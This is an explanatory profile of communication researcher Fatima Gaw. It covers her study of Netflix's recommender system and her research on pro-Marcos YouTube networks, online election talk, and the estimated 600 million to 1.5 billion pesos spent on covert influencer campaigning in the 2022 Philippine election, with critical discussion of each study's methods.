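# Fatima Gaw: Career, Research and Public Views on Political Manipulation in the Philippines

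## Who is Fatima Gaw, and how did she come to study online politics?

Fatima Gaw is a Filipino communication researcher who studies how social media platforms, their algorithms and the people who make a living on them shape politics in the Philippines. Her best-known work is about the May 2022 election, in which Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr., the son of a former dictator, won the presidency.

Outside her field, Gaw is known mostly for an estimate of what political camps spent that year on social media influencers who campaigned for them covertly. *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2023) estimates the total at between 600 million and 1.5 billion pesos (roughly 11 to 27 million US dollars). The Inquirer, a national newspaper, used the upper figure in its headline, *A P1.5-B industry* (2023). Such payments go through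 middlemen and leave no public record, and the team says nobody had tried to estimate their total before.

### Education and posts

Gaw earned a bachelor's degree in broadcast communication, magna cum laude, at the University of the Philippines (UP), and then a master's in digital communication and culture at the University of Sydney. The Sydney library holds her 2019 thesis under her fuller name, Marie Fatima Gaw, so a search for her publications may need both names.

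By the spring of 2022, about a month before the vote, she was an assistant professor in the Department of Communication Research at UP Diliman, the university's main campus (BusinessWorld, 2022). She also co-convened the department's Philippine Media Monitoring Laboratory, which ran Digital Public Pulse, a project on online election talk. By July 2023 she had moved to the United States as a doctoral student in Media, Technology and Society at Northwestern University, where she works with Erik Nisbet, director of its Center for Communication & Public Policy.

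She had not finished the doctorate by mid-2025. *‘À la carte’ influence operations*, a July story by Hanopol, Caling and Taruc (2025) for the Philippine fact-checking outlet VERA Files, called her a PhD candidate. At an American university, that usually means a student who has passed the qualifying stage and is writing a dissertation. Northwestern's Center for Communication & Public Policy also called her a PhD candidate, and named her as a graduate research affiliate, in an undated notice about one of her articles.

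It is unclear whether she still holds the UP post. *Covert political campaigning* (2025), by Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, lists Northwestern as her only affiliation. Four of her five co-authors were also at universities abroad. Three of them listed a Philippine campus as well, and the fourth, the economist Al-Habbyel Yusoph, describes himself as a former UP professor. This suggests that Gaw has left too, but an author list is weak evidence of whether someone still holds a job. Her author page at Philippine E-Journals, a database of the country's academic journals, still places her at UP Diliman, though it covers only two papers from her years there.

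### The Netflix thesis

Her first substantial piece of research, *Algorithmic logics of taste* (Gaw, 2019), was about Netflix rather than elections. It examined the idea of taste built into the company's recommender system, the software that predicts what a user will want to see and selects or ranks content accordingly.

Gaw started from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of cultural intermediaries, such as critics, editors and broadcasters, who teach audiences what is worth liking by presenting some works and passing over others. She argued that algorithms now do this too. People outside Netflix, however, can't study and dispute its code the way they can a critic's reviews.

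Technography is a way around that obstacle. Gaw adapted it from the media scholar Taina Bucher, who proposed it in 2016. The researcher sets aside the code and studies an algorithm from outside, asking what it does and what it assumes about people. She starts with documents about the system. For a recommender system, these might include engineers' talks, patents, press interviews and help pages, which show what its makers want from it and how they imagine its viewers. She then examines traces of how the system behaves with users, such as which titles appear, in what order and under what labels, and what changes after someone finishes a film or abandons it after ten minutes. Finally, she compares the documents with the traces and works out what logic would account for both.

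The result describes behaviour and the assumptions behind it, but doesn't show exactly how the software is built. Two quite different programs could leave the same traces, and a company's writing about its own product is partly advertising.

Gaw concluded that the Netflix system treats taste as a set of rules, by which she meant "universal, definite and durable assumptions about cultural identities and objects". Suppose a man watches four Korean dramas because his mother is staying with him. He could explain this to his friends, but a system that works by such rules would count the dramas as evidence of his own taste and change the titles it shows him. He would have no good way to dispute that reasoning. Gaw's complaint was that viewers choose among options the system has set in advance, "without adequate mechanisms for negotiation".

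She went further and argued that the recommender helps to reproduce existing social structures, because it sorts people into the social categories on which taste already rests. For this she borrowed the sociologist Scott Lash's term "post-hegemonic power", meaning power that works through the way a system operates more than through persuasion. This is the least secure part of the argument, because documents and traces can show that the categories exist and that the software acts on them, but not how much this changes anyone's taste, let alone their place in society.

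Gaw acknowledged some of this, writing that research on algorithms is always partial and limited, and she set out directions for further work. She also thought that the system's errors leave people room to reject its picture of them. *Media, Culture & Society* published a journal version of the study in 2022.

### The politics she turned to

After Sydney, Gaw's research became more political. She and Jon Benedik Bunquin, a UP colleague who became her most frequent co-author, analysed the network of Twitter posts around #MassTestingPH, a hashtag from the Covid-19 pandemic. The 2022 election then drew much research on social media.

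Filipinos elect their president and vice-president separately, and parties matter less than personalities. Gaw and colleagues, in their 2025 article, describe fragile political institutions, power concentrated in a small elite, and a long history of trading favours for votes. Voters divide by class and region, and few have a lasting tie to a party or ideology. Celebrities often win office. Personal popularity therefore matters a great deal for candidates, and social media is a cheap way to build it.

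Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 with vocal support online. Mocha Uson, an entertainer with millions of Facebook followers, campaigned for him and later took a job in his government. During his term, a network of Facebook accounts promoted his war on drugs and his attacks on the press. In 2020 Facebook removed some of them for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them.

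The 2022 race set Marcos Jr. against Leni Robredo, then the vice-president. Marcos's running mate was Duterte's daughter Sara, so the ticket joined two political families and, according to the 2023 report by Gaw and colleagues, two established online propaganda networks. Marcos's slogan, *Babangon Muli* ("we will rise again"), relied on a flattering memory of his father's rule that online accounts had promoted for years. A March survey put him at 60%, which Robredo's supporters found hard to believe after seeing the crowds at her "pink" rallies. Marcos and Sara Duterte both won.

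Filipinos use social media heavily. BusinessWorld columnist Eric Gutierrez wrote in 2022 that 61% of Filipinos had Facebook accounts and spent an average of six hours a day on their phones, though he gave no source for either number. Sombatpoonsiri (2026) writes that about 64% of Southeast Asia's 680 million people are active social media users.

Election law caps spending on advertising, including online advertising, but does not cover most other kinds of campaign communication. In 2021 the Commission on Elections ordered candidates to report any "social media associates" under contract, including influencers, but according to Gaw and colleagues, no candidate has complied. Marcos allegedly spent nothing on Facebook advertisements, although he was the most visible candidate there.

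### Why "influence operation" and not "fake news"

Journalists and politicians tend to call all of this fake news. Gaw prefers a wider term, and her choice determines what she counts as evidence.

Disinformation is false or misleading information that people deliberately make and spread for political or other gain. It can take the form of a deepfake, which is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Gaw and her colleagues list deepfakes, memes and fake news stories as kinds of digital manipulation. An influence operation is an organised, often hidden effort to manipulate public opinion, with or without false claims. Gaw calls it covert political campaigning when people run one for an election without disclosing the link between campaigner and candidate. A political influencer is someone who became popular on social media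 and uses that following to promote a candidate, party or cause. Her team excluded journalists and politicians, whose standing comes from elsewhere.

The argument for the wider term is that much of this campaigning involves no lie. A campaign might, for example, pay a popular vlogger to spend a day with a candidate and post a warm, accurate film about it. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, the platform would have no false claim to remove, and the vlogger could call the film a personal opinion. Yet the audience would not know that the candidate's side paid for it, and the film may rely on a story that falsehoods established years earlier, such as the golden age under the elder Marcos. Gaw and colleagues argue in the 2023 report that a researcher who looks only for disinformation will miss this kind of campaigning and the money behind it. Jonathan Corpus Ong and others had already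 proposed "influence operations" as the broader frame for the same election in the Shorenstein Center's *Parallel Public Spheres* (2022), and Gaw's team drew on their work.

The choice also has consequences for law. The Philippine House of Representatives has approved a Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, which, according to CIVICUS's *Responding to disinformation can’t mean giving the government a mandate* (2026), would make it a crime to deliberately create and spread harmful false information. A law like this would not apply to the vlogger's film.

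But the wider term is harder to apply. Anyone can check whether a claim is false, but to show that a post belongs to an influence operation, a researcher has to prove there was an arrangement behind it, and the people who make such arrangements avoid writing them down. An unpaid enthusiast who posts about Marcos every day may look exactly like a paid one. The 2023 report is also not entirely consistent about concealment. Gaw and colleagues define covert influence operations by their "concealed, disguised, or opaque activities", but two pages later they write that influencers can do political influence work without opaque strategies. The two statements fit together only if the commission is hidden and the content can be open.

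### An old problem in a new field

Gaw was again studying something that its owners keep hidden, and her team's approach resembles the one in her thesis. In the 2023 report, Gaw and colleagues describe a missing link between the politicians who order influence operations, the workers who supply them and the posts that the public sees. They did not expect to expose that link directly, so they proposed to approximate it by triangulation, which means using several kinds of data and methods on the same question and seeing where the answers agree. This is close in spirit to technography, which infers how an inaccessible mechanism works from what people say about it and the traces it leaves. The resemblance is an inference from comparing the works, since the 2025 article cites neither Bucher nor the thesis.

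Gaw also returned to the role of intermediaries, this time as brokers. For *Influence Operations as Brokerage*, Gaw, Agonos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who led or staffed influence operations in 2022. They concluded that these operatives do for politicians online some of what local power brokers have long done in person, such as building relationships with voters, while making it harder to hold anyone accountable. The thesis had also expressed hope that users can escape an algorithm's categories. Gaw made a similar point during the 2022 campaign, when she wrote on Facebook that the boundaries between online social spaces are "more porous than you think".

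The biggest change in Gaw's work was the role of the algorithm, which was central to her thesis but is only one part of a market in her election research. In that market, platforms' payment rules determine who can make a living as an influencer, and campaigns compete to hire them. Her evidence changed accordingly, from documents and platform traces towards accounts from people who do the work. *Towards the Comparative Study of Domestic Influence Operations*, a 2026 article Gaw co-wrote with Ruijgrok, Berenschot and others, uses 78 interviews with industry insiders in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand to examine why such campaigns differ between the three countries. Insiders can describe deals that no platform trace would reveal, but the interviews include only those who were willing to talk. In *Covert political campaigning*, Gaw and colleagues concede that influencers may enter this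 work by routes their informants never mentioned.

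## What did her studies of YouTube and the 2022 online debate find?

Before Gaw's team turned to insiders, she studied political content that was publicly available online. She studied YouTube with Cheryll Ruth Soriano, a professor of communication at De La Salle University in Manila, where Gaw also lectured at the time. Then she and Bunquin mapped a year of election talk on three platforms. Both projects found that pro-Marcos accounts were prominent, but neither measured how many votes this won Marcos.

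### Searching YouTube for "Marcos history"

Soriano and Gaw wanted to know what YouTube would show someone curious about the Marcos dictatorship. They searched YouTube for "Marcos history," a phrase from the top searches on Google Trends, using browsers without cookies so that viewing history would not affect the results. As they explained in an article for Rappler, a Philippine news site, they recorded the videos in the search results and then the ones YouTube listed under "Up Next" after a click. They did this on three separate days and collected 600 videos.

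Amateurs, meaning people with no tie to an institution or professional group, had made eight of the top ten videos. Sangkay Janjan TV, a channel with almost 700,000 subscribers, topped the list with a video that had 1.9 million views. It imagined that the Philippines would be a global superpower if the Marcoses had stayed in power. Top videos also claimed that the country's decline began only after Marcos fell, and denied that his regime had tortured people. YouTube's first recommendations came from the same pro-Marcos channels, and in later rounds these and similar "conspiracy" channels made up around 80% of the network. News organisations and historical institutions rarely appeared, although they had published plenty about the period.

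YouTube also recommended channels belonging to Marcos's party and to Bongbong Marcos, so a viewer who started with a question about the 1970s could end up on a candidate's channel. In a December 2021 lecture covered by Rappler, Soriano said the videos built on each other to tell one story, that the country had been great under Marcos and could be great again only under another Marcos.

Soriano and Gaw argue that YouTube's recommendations make a repeated claim seem corroborated. The superpower claim sounds absurd alone, but less so when seemingly unconnected people take it for granted in the next few videos. This is plausible, but they analysed videos and didn't test viewers. They also used only one search phrase on three days. Their browser had no viewing history, so its recommendations may differ from those shown to someone who has watched YouTube for years.

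Arnold Alamon, a sociologist who responded to Soriano's lecture, added that people embrace half-truths because these give meaning to their lives. If many Filipinos already want such videos, a ranking system that rewards popularity will promote them even if no one manipulates it. The study can't separate that demand from the creators' tactics or YouTube's influence.

### How networked political brokerage works

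In *Platforms, alternative influence, and networked political brokerage on YouTube*, Soriano and Gaw called this arrangement networked political brokerage, in which influencers, their audiences and a platform's rules together carry a political agenda to the public. They drew on technography, the method Gaw had used on Netflix. A traditional broker might be a village leader who delivers votes to a mayor, but on YouTube no single person does all the brokering.

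In *Broadcasting anti-media populism in the Philippines*, Soriano and Gaw (2022) applied the idea of brokerage to influencers who attacked the press during the shutdown of ABS-CBN, the country's oldest media network. Lawmakers had refused to renew its broadcasting franchise in July 2020. Soriano and Gaw had already discussed one such influencer, who calls himself Banat By, in an analysis they co-wrote for Rappler. They didn't use the word "brokerage" there, but the case has most of its elements.

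Influencers make partisan content look like a news broadcast. After the franchise decision, Banat By and a fellow commentator, Carlos Munda, interviewed live a congressman who had withdrawn his authorship of the ABS-CBN bill. They wore headphones, spoke into studio microphones and sat above a title banner, much like the hosts on ABS-CBN's own radio channel, Teleradyo. The interview was entirely critical of the network. Soriano and Gaw noted that such commentators choose guests who suit their side and call the media "trolls" before anyone can call them that. Unlike newsreaders, they also joke, talk like ordinary Filipinos and greet subscribers by name.

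YouTube supplies the airtime, live chat and viewers, and anyone can open a channel without an editor checking it. In their Rappler piece, Soriano and Gaw wrote that the algorithm shows these videos to people already inclined to agree and keeps them away from people who would doubt them, but they gave no measurements for this there.

Vloggers can also earn money from YouTube. CMFR's *Rappler documentary reveals YouTube role in pro-Marcos vloggers’ disinformation drive*, a press watchdog's account of a film about pro-Marcos vloggers, reports the vloggers' estimates that a channel with 10,000 subscribers could earn up to 25,000 pesos a month (about 450 US dollars), and one with 100,000 up to 400,000 pesos (about 7,300 dollars). Viewers could also donate during live streams. All of them said money was their main incentive. These figures are self-reported maximums, and Banat By's income may have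 been quite different, but they show why someone might campaign every day without a politician's money.

Audiences also help spread these videos. Banat By had more than 387,000 subscribers, and the interview had almost 128,000 views when Soriano and Gaw wrote about it. Supporters celebrated in the comments over the network's defeat, and influencers such as Mocha Uson shared this kind of content on other platforms. Views, likes and comments also help a video rise in YouTube's rankings, which brings in more viewers.

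Some of those viewers repeat the message offline. *Politics* (2023), a chapter by Soriano and Earvin Cabalquinto on the same kind of brokerage, opens with a Manila driver who kept YouTube commentary on in his car in 2019. He repeated the YouTuber's lines to Soriano, his passenger, and told her that the country might be rich by now if Marcos had stayed.

The congressman, meanwhile, got a friendly interview that looked like news. No politician has to pay anyone for this to work. Responsibility is hard to assign because the influencer is only giving an opinion, YouTube is only ranking videos, and the viewers are only sharing what they like. Many of the videos break no rule when moderators review them individually, so Soriano and Gaw want YouTube to judge how videos work together in a network.

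The concept describes well how the parts fit together, but it doesn't measure how much each part matters. A researcher would need YouTube's internal data, or an experiment that changed what people saw, to tell whether Banat By would have had half its audience or nearly all of it without recommendations.

### A year of election talk

Digital Public Pulse, a larger project, covered all sides of the election. Gaw and Bunquin ran it from the Philippine Media Monitoring Laboratory, which brought together researchers in communication, political science and data science. They collected public posts from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube between 9 May 2021 and election day, 9 May 2022, and divided the year into quarters. They released results for the first two quarters in January and February 2022, during the campaign, and a full report that October.

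The team started with election keywords, such as candidates' names, and built a network map for each platform. On the YouTube map, each point was a channel, and a line joined two channels if YouTube recommended one alongside the other. The lines represented retweets, replies and mentions on Twitter, and shared posts on Facebook. Bunquin told DZUP, the university's radio station, that connections on Twitter are more deliberate because users make them, whereas an algorithm makes YouTube's. Software then grouped accounts with many links to each other into clusters, and the researchers worked out what the members of each cluster had in common.

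UP Diliman's *New media actors* reports that the YouTube data for the first half-year covered 2,057 channels. This total adds the two quarterly networks, of 650 and 1,407 channels, so it may count some channels twice. The Twitter data included 2,135,339 tweets. For Facebook, the laboratory worked with Rappler, which appears on the maps as a news outlet. Rappler also reported the results, so its coverage wasn't independent of the project.

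**Marcos on YouTube.** Between August and October 2021, Marcos's own channel and those of his campaigners and supporters made up 38% of the YouTube network, against 27.72% for mainstream news, Rappler reported. The 38% included channels devoted to Duterte, to the elder Marcos and to a joint Marcos–Sara Duterte ticket. Rappler described this as rising influence, but whether the share rose depends on how the previous quarter is counted. The team had then placed 26% of the network in groups aligned with the two camps and another 20% in groups that the algorithm merely linked to them, so the share either rose from 26% or fell from 46%. The number of channels grew on either count because the whole network had more than doubled.

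The trend is clearer over the full year. Inquirer's *Mainstream media still chief source, but influencers gain role in discourse* (2022) summarised the final report as finding that Marcos-aligned communities dominated YouTube in the second half of the year. However, the team's slides from a later presentation of Digital Public Pulse show that the largest YouTube cluster in the last quarter consisted of Department of Education channels and tutorials on how voting works. The Marcos–Duterte cluster was second in size and mainstream news fifth.

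Some partisan channels also passed themselves off as news. For Rappler's *The rise of Meta-partisan ‘news’ ecosystems on YouTube* (2022), Gaw, Ira Cruz and Luisa Pineda searched 3,453 channels and found 124 outside the mainstream press that used words like "news" or "balita" (Tagalog for news) in their video titles. They were about 4% of the network but were densely linked to one another, and most were in the same cluster as Marcos's official channel and the state broadcaster. One of them, Duterte News Report, put the label "news.ph" over a CNN Philippines newscast.

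The merger of the Marcos and Duterte networks was clearest on Facebook. From May to July 2021, separate clusters supported the Marcos family, the Dutertes, and Senator Bong Go, a close Duterte ally. By August to October, they had merged into one "supercluster" with 21.26% of the sharing network, according to Rappler. Sara Duterte did not enter the vice-presidential race until 13 November, so the supporters' networks had joined before the official ticket existed. But the merger was incomplete. Another cluster, with 19.6% of the network, included both accounts aligned with President Duterte and supporters of two rival candidates, Isko Moreno and Panfilo Lacson. The Marcos–Sara Duterte cluster was still the largest on Facebook in the final quarter.

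Rappler reported that a Marcos network on Twitter was "virtually absent" until July 2021 and then grew quickly. It consisted mostly of supporters, whereas the cluster around Robredo included both her supporters and her attackers. The team also saw a surge in accounts that had no identifiable owner or had since disappeared. They suggested that the surge might be part of a coordinated campaign, but Bunquin said the finding needed deeper investigation.

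News outlets remained the most visible source of political information on YouTube, and as a group they drew the most interactions on Twitter, although the project is often summarised as showing the decline of the press. The outlets' reach beyond people who already followed the news did shrink. Their page rank on YouTube, a score that a channel gains when other well-connected channels link to it, fell every quarter. By the end of the season, influencers did more than news outlets to connect different audiences there. On Facebook, politicians overtook the media as a source in the last quarter, according to PIDS, a government research institute that hosted a presentation of the study.

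The news group's share on YouTube fell from 32% to 28% between the first two quarters, but if these percentages are shares of channels, the group grew from about 210 to 390 channels. The final report gave two possible explanations for the falling share. Viewers may have lost interest in conventional election coverage, or so many partisan channels may have become active that they crowded it out. In the second case, the share could have fallen even if nobody watched less news.

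### Visibility, votes and money

Gaw and Bunquin's slides describe their findings as "not representative of the Filipino population" and "not a dipstick of public opinion". The maps show which accounts are prominent, which ones cluster together and how this changes, but not who watched a video to the end, who believed it, or who then voted for Marcos.

Candidates could be highly visible online in the 2022 election and still do badly at the polls. In the final quarter, the two largest Twitter clusters both centred on Robredo's supporters and mainstream media, but she lost heavily. Lacson, who won less than 2% of the vote, is a clearer example. In a study published by Rappler (2022), Bunquin and co-authors looked for coordinated sharing among apparently non-political pages, and the candidate content they found came from pages linked to Lacson or Manny Pacquiao. At 11:42:56 on 29 September 2021,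 different pages posted 51 copies of the same content, part of a pattern of synchronised posts supporting Lacson. By contrast, Rappler's *Non-traditional actors overtake mainstream media in election discourse online* (2022) reported that meme pages and buy-and-sell groups on Facebook tended to share posts favouring Marcos.

A survey is better suited to explaining votes. In *Continuity, history, and identity*, Dulay, Hicken and colleagues (2023) used nationally representative survey data to identify what predicted an intention to vote for Marcos, who won 59% of the vote. Support for Duterte was a strong predictor, which fits the merger on Facebook. So was a favourable view of the elder Marcos and martial law, which the YouTube videos promoted. The third strong predictor was language group, an old regional division that the network maps don't capture.

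Age, education and income did not predict the vote. This counts against the popular idea that Marcos won because YouTube misled people too young to remember martial law, although Gaw's studies don't depend on that idea. The survey results also don't show where people got their favourable view of the dictatorship. It might have come from YouTube, their parents, or both, and people who already held it may have looked for the videos. *Coattailing for Regime Continuity* (2024), based on a survey of 1,500 Filipinos, found that trust in social media was associated with voting for Marcos. This is closer to a direct link, but the sample wasn't random, and the correlation doesn't show which came first.

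The maps are even weaker evidence of payment. Rappler reported that the team listed five signs of "networked political manipulation", including influential accounts that platforms had suspended or taken down before the researchers could analyse them. None of the five identifies a payer. In their first report, Gaw and Bunquin said they could not tell paid campaigning from genuine support on YouTube. Gaw suspected there was a lot of paid campaigning, because YouTube had stopped accepting political advertisements and candidates still had to reach its viewers. To find out, she needed evidence about the deals themselves.

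## How did her team identify and price covert influencer campaigning?

Gaw looked for that evidence with five colleagues: Bunquin, the political scientist Jose Mari Lanuza, the sociologist Samuel Cabbuag, the anthropologist Noreen Sapalo and the economist Al-Habbyel Yusoph. Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media, funded the study and published it in July 2023. The journal *New Media & Society* published a shorter version online in January 2025 and in print in 2026.

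Earlier researchers had mostly studied bots, trolls and fake accounts, so knowledge of the market behind them was very incomplete, according to *The Political Economy of Social Media Influence Operations in the Philippines*, Bruns's (2023) notes on a talk Gaw gave in October 2023. Her team used interviews to learn how the deals worked, software to identify accounts that had probably taken part, and an economic model to price those accounts' posts.

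### What insiders said about the deals

The team first monitored the social media pages of the three leading presidential candidates and the three leading vice-presidential candidates from October 2021 to May 2022. They read the posts that drew the most reactions and noted which influencers appeared around them. Influencers often repeated a campaign's message without tagging the candidate, and candidates generally didn't acknowledge the influencers.

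The team used these observations to list people to approach. Between July 2022 and March 2023, they interviewed 21 people: 11 influencers, five campaign managers and staff, and five consultants, one of whom had led a small team of trolls. Only 16% of the people they invited agreed to take part. Some withdrew after reading the consent form, and others sent hostile emails. Many of the influencers they interviewed said they had campaigned as volunteers, though they knew of others who took money.

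None of the informants described a written contract. A campaign could check an influencer's work by looking at the account. Neither side could expose the other without damaging itself, which one informant called a "Mexican stand-off". Operators tested smaller influencers by ordering one piece of content and watching how the audience responded, and kept prominent ones on a monthly retainer. One informant closed a deal with a well-known influencer inside a Ferris wheel at a shopping mall. The influencer would get 500,000 pesos a month (about 9,000 US dollars) and luxury vehicles to switch from attacking a politician to praising him or her.

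Prices varied widely. One consultant said a TikTok post cost 5,000 to 30,000 pesos, but had also paid an influencer 3 million for a single short video. Another influencer turned down offers of 25,000 pesos at the start of the election period, then 50,000, and then 250,000 in the last two months. At the low end, the troll team earned 20,000 pesos a month for 40 videos, or 500 pesos each, and gave the videos to a middleman to post.

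Gaw and colleagues attribute several striking details to the same political consultant, including the TikTok price range, the remark that famous influencers earn millions, and the account of deals that leave no paper trail. These details are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if they came from separate sources. The interviews are stronger evidence that the trade was informal, because influencers, consultants and the troll leader all described it that way. They also show that the secret clients included civil society groups, which had paid some influencers to promote fact-checks and wanted the payment kept quiet.

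### Eighteen signs of covert campaigning

To find out how many accounts were involved, the team collected public posts about the election from Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. They kept accounts large enough to earn money on their platform, meaning at least 10,000 followers, or 1,000 subscribers on YouTube. They excluded news organisations, government offices, politicians and pages that openly described themselves as supporters' communities. In the journal version, Gaw and colleagues report examining 44,530 influencer accounts.

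They scored each account on 18 indicators, which covered its network (whom it was connected to), its behaviour (how it posted) and its content (what it posted). Their published list has 16 entries and reaches 18 if one counts its three measures of centrality separately. Three of the indicators show how this worked:

- Betweenness centrality, a network indicator, counts how often an account lies on the path between two others. An account with a high score links communities that would otherwise have little contact, so a message can spread widely through it.
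- Distributed amplification, a behavioural indicator, counts how often an account shared a link within 60 seconds of its first appearance. The team ignored anyone who did this fewer than five times. The Facebook accounts they eventually flagged averaged about 120.
- Partisanship, a content indicator, counts words from a list of political names and slogans, such as "BBM" (for Bongbong Marcos) and "Uniteam". On YouTube and TikTok the software could read only titles, captions and hashtags, so it missed whatever people said in the videos.

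The team rescaled every indicator to run from 0 to 1, averaged the scores within each of the three groups, and added up the three averages, for a maximum total of 3. On each platform, they flagged the outliers, or accounts with unusually high totals. The cut-off was 0.28 on TikTok, 0.25 on Facebook, 0.10 on Twitter and 0.07 on YouTube. They also dropped accounts with fewer than four posts.

This left 1,425 accounts, about 3% of the total: 587 on YouTube, 544 on TikTok, 207 on Facebook and 87 on Twitter. (The detailed tables and the journal version have 584 for YouTube and 89 for Twitter.) The team put the number of influencers at 584 or more, lower than the number of accounts because one influencer may run several.

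An account flagged as an outlier was not necessarily paid. Gaw and colleagues argue that a volunteer, or a vlogger seeking advertising revenue, might score high on a few indicators but not on enough of them to stand out. This is plausible for Facebook, where the flagged accounts tended to share the same links and even the same scripts. It is much less convincing for YouTube, which had the most flagged accounts and the lowest cut-off. Channels there stood out mainly because YouTube recommended them alongside many others, so a popular, opinionated vlogger with no client could easily have been flagged. The team concedes that the scores show "little evidence of manipulation" on that platform.

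Some of the more obvious signs of deception were also rare among the flagged accounts. None seemed to pose as non-political, few imitated a news outlet's name, and conspiracy theories were uncommon. Gaw and colleagues write that the fieldwork partly validated the list, but they give no error rate. They presume that these accounts worked on commission but have not proved it for any of them.

The team then used K-means clustering, a technique that groups cases with similar scores, to sort the accounts by the tactics they used. After reading the profiles and posts in each group, they described seven types.

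| Type | What the influencers typically did |
|---|---|
| "Amateur" commentators and curators | Explained politics in casual live chats, with a bias that showed only across many videos |
| Hyper-partisan influencers | Spread the message of the day and defended the candidate against criticism |
| Stan accounts (fan accounts devoted to one politician) | Made TikTok montages of the politician's speeches, jokes and family moments |
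| Trending influencers | Set campaign footage to popular songs and dances |
| Alt-news and entertainment media | Presented partisan material as news, under names with words like "Daily" or "Headline" |
| Mainstream popular influencers | Endorsed a candidate in a way that suited their existing brand |
| Polarizing influencers | Mobilised committed supporters and attacked the other side |

The types included influencers from different political camps. Among the polarizing influencers, Marcos's supporters mostly made their own videos and memes on TikTok, while Robredo's mostly shared existing material, including fact-checks, on Twitter.

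### Putting a price on the posts

The team had no price list for political posts, so they based their estimates on advertising fees. A public relations firm gave them past fees for more than 300 influencers who had worked for commercial brands, and they used these to estimate how the price of a post rises with the number of followers. They applied the TikTok fees, which were the lowest, to all four platforms. For the upper estimate of about 1.5 billion pesos, they assumed influencers were paid per post and multiplied each account's price by its number of election posts. For the lower estimate of about 600 million pesos, they assumed that the most expensive influencers were on retainers.

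| Platform | Flagged accounts | Average posts | Average price per post (pesos) | Pay-per-post total (million pesos) | Retainer total (million pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 207 | 252 | 14,752 | 939.4 | 311.4 |
| YouTube | 584 | 51 | 16,337 | 460.6 | 213.5 |
| TikTok | 544 | 15 | 12,412 | 94.3 | 47.5 |
| Twitter | 89 | 57 | 10,328 | 42.2 | 25.7 |

The totals average about 1.05 million pesos (19,000 dollars) per account under pay-per-post and 420,000 pesos (7,600 dollars) under the retainer model, across 1,425 accounts. But few accounts were close to these averages. Under pay-per-post, the average Facebook account cost about 4.5 million pesos and the average TikTok account about 170,000. Facebook had 15% of the accounts but 61% of the cost, mainly because influencers there posted much more often.

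The number of posts also explains why the two models diverge. At Facebook's average price, an influencer who posted 20 times would cost about 295,000 pesos, and one who posted 1,000 times would cost 14.75 million. In the retainer model, the team assigned the most expensive quarter of accounts a single fee, equal to the cost of an account at the bottom of that quarter. If that fee were 2 million pesos, the first influencer would still cost 295,000, but the second would cost 2 million instead of 14.75 million.

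On Facebook, this cap removed 628 million pesos, two-thirds of the gap between the two totals. If the team set the cap separately for each platform, as their results suggest, the whole Facebook reduction came from about 52 accounts, an average of 12 million pesos each. The choice between 600 million and 1.5 billion pesos depends heavily on what a few dozen very busy Facebook accounts earned, and the team had no data on that. They call the retainer figure the result of a "what-if" analysis.

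Both totals use the same list of accounts and the same advertising prices, so a mistake in either would shift both, and the range between them is not a margin of error. The team probably overestimated some costs by pricing every election post they counted from a flagged account, since an influencer on commission may also post for free. They knew that some accounts might be unpaid, and treated the cost of those as the value of the work. Other choices make the totals too low. The prices leave out any premium for attacking opponents or switching sides, and the model covers only the presidential and vice-presidential races and excludes what influencers earned from the platforms.

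One rough check on the estimate comes from the interviews, in which volunteers valued their own campaign work at 150,000 to 1 million pesos, close to the model's averages. This suggests that the estimate is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but it doesn't show which end of the range is more accurate. For the busiest accounts, the lower figure seems more realistic, since few clients would pay full price for a thousandth post and the informants said that big names were on retainers. Later reports often quote only the higher figure of 1.5 billion pesos, as the Inquirer did in its headline.

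The team also divided the retainer total by candidate, based on whom each influencer supported. They assigned 351 million pesos to Marcos, 135 million to Robredo, 42 million to Isko Moreno and 1 million to Manny Pacquiao, and couldn't assign the rest. They call these estimates crude because they had no data that tied open support for a candidate to payment. Marcos's share is 59% of the total, the same as his share of the vote. This may be a coincidence, but it is also roughly what one would expect if many of these influencers were unpaid supporters.

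The journal's cost tables print several dollar amounts next to the wrong platform, so the peso figures are safer to reuse. The follower totals also imply that the team priced 657 TikTok accounts, not 544, though TikTok is too small a part of the total for this to matter much. The team hoped to refine the model for the 2025 midterm elections and asked insiders to send better price data. *Chasing the Wind?* (Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo, 2026) has since discussed the methods of influence operations in those elections.

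### The people who run the operations

*Influence Operations as Brokerage*, Gaw's study with Mariam Jayne Agonos, Kris Ruijgrok and Gerard Martin Suarez, draws on interviews with people who said outright that they had been paid. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences funded it, and the *International Journal of Communication* published it. Six field researchers found workers through their contacts in marketing, governance and outsourcing. They first asked whether a person had worked on a political campaign that used tactics such as trolling or disinformation, and then whether the job came with regular pay. Of the 27 people they interviewed, 22 met both conditions, of whom eight led operations and 14 staffed them. Nine of the 22 had worked for the pro-administration side, six for the opposition and five for several camps, and two didn't disclose which side they had worked for.

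They described an operation much like an ordinary company. An intermediary acting for the politician hires a lead, often a political consultant. The lead directs a small team that may include content creators, data analysts and managers of troll accounts, and hires outsiders such as video editors and small influencers when needed. The staff never meet the client and don't have to agree with the client. A team may also lend its staff to another campaign.

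A troll manager whom Gaw and colleagues call Bayawan started with 50 fake accounts, which he registered with SIM cards and tracked in spreadsheets. He gave each one a persona and spaced out the registrations so that Facebook wouldn't notice. He thought 500 accounts were worth about 100,000 pesos, or 200 pesos each. Much of the work was flattery. "I know it's stupid but you have to do it right?" one strategist said of a team video that presented a candidate as the second coming of Manuel Quezon, a former president whom the candidate resembled.

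Some of these workers had contracts, unlike the influencers in the earlier study. Official campaigns and agencies put them on the regular payroll under another job title. Other intermediaries put nothing in writing. The same strategist described fake firms that existed only to hide the paper trail and closed when the work was done.

Gaw and colleagues identify four ways these operations act as brokers between politicians and voters: they have a standing organisation that can serve one client after another, they manufacture reputations, they build relationships with voters on a large scale, and they hide who is responsible. Traditional local brokers rely on real ties to their neighbours in one place, while influence operations without such ties use data on what people like and fear to win over online communities anywhere. Influence operations also have someone in charge, which needn't be true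 of the networked political brokerage on YouTube that Soriano and Gaw had described.

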